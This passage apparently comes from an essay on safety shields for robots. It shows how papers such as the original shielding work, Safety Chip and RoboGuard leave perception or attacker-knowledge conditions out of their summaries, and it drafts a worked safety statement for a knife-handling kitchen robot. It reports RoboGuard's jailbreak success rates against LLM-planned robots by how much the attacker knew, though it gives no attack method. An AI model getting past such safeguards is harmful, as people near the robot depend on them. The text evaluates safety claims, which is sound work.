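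### Where the condition gets lost

One can test any sentence about a shield by asking whether it could still be true if the robot's camera were covered. Claims about plans or reports pass because neither depends on what is in the room, but claims about the world pass only if they state the condition they depend on.

The original shielding paper and Safety Chip both state a condition on their results in the body and leave it out of their own summaries. The original shielding paper introduces the function that reads the true state in its fourth section. Its introduction says that the correctness of the system's execution is assured however quickly the learning converges, and the abstracts of both the 2017 version and the version that Alshiekh and colleagues published in 2018 mention neither labels nor a model of the environment. Safety Chip gives its condition, perfect truth values, in half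 a sentence in the body and claims strict adherence in the abstract.

The SELP abstract by Wu and colleagues passes the test, because both the preprint and the conference version describe plans that adhere to the user's commands. Purdue's article changed this to a claim that rules are enforced. The paper never stated a condition about perception in words, so the university's writers had none to copy.

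RoboGuard's summary omits a condition about what the attacker knows. The abstract gives a rate below 3 per cent, and the conclusion adds that this holds even in adversarial settings. The results table supports this for attackers who knew little about the system or could see only its map. But the rate was 3.8 per cent for attackers who could read the generated rules, and 5.2 per cent for those who could see both the rules and the map. These higher rates are still far below 92 per cent, and they are discussed in the paper's text. Both the planner and RoboGuard ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, so these percentages may not hold for a current robot.

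Half a dozen papers and one press article are too few to show how common such losses are. In this group, most of the losses happened before any journalist or press office was involved.

### A statement for the kitchen robot

A manufacturer could describe the kitchen robot's second rule without any of these errors. In an invented example, testers let the robot pick up knives 15,000 times in the kitchen where it will work, which takes about ten days at one a minute, and the detector misreads none. By the earlier calculation, the manufacturer can state with 95 per cent confidence that the misreading rate is at most 0.02 per cent, and therefore that the probability of a breach over 50 pick-ups is at most 1 per cent under any policy. Rule 1 needs a separate statement because *near* comes from a different detector, whose misses tend to persist.

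A brochure could read: "In the tested kitchen, the chance that the robot takes a knife into the handover area is at most 1 per cent over 50 pick-ups, with 95 per cent confidence in the test data." The full version would read as follows.

> After picking up a knife, the robot stays out of the handover area until it has released the knife. If it picks one up inside the area, it has one step to leave. We have 95 per cent confidence that the probability of breaking this rule at least once in 50 knife pick-ups, about one working day, is at most 1 per cent, whatever actions the robot's policy proposes. A learned detector on the gripper camera reports when the robot has picked up a knife, the joint encoders report when it has released one, and its position on its map shows whether it is in the handover area. The limit allows for detector errors, but assumes that the encoders and the position are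 correct and that the motors carry out the actions the shield allows. It rests on 15,000 pick-ups of this kitchen's own eleven knives, at random positions and times of day, which we treat as independent trials. A person recorded what the gripper held each time, and the detector misread no knife. The shield never left the robot without an allowed action. In 1,000 pick-ups of spatulas, the detector mistook 40 for knives, and the shield then closed the handover area unnecessarily. The limit does not cover new knives, covered blades, lighting that did not occur in the test, a knife that a person puts into the gripper, a restart with a knife already in the gripper, any later version of the detector, or injuries that happen without a breach of this rule.
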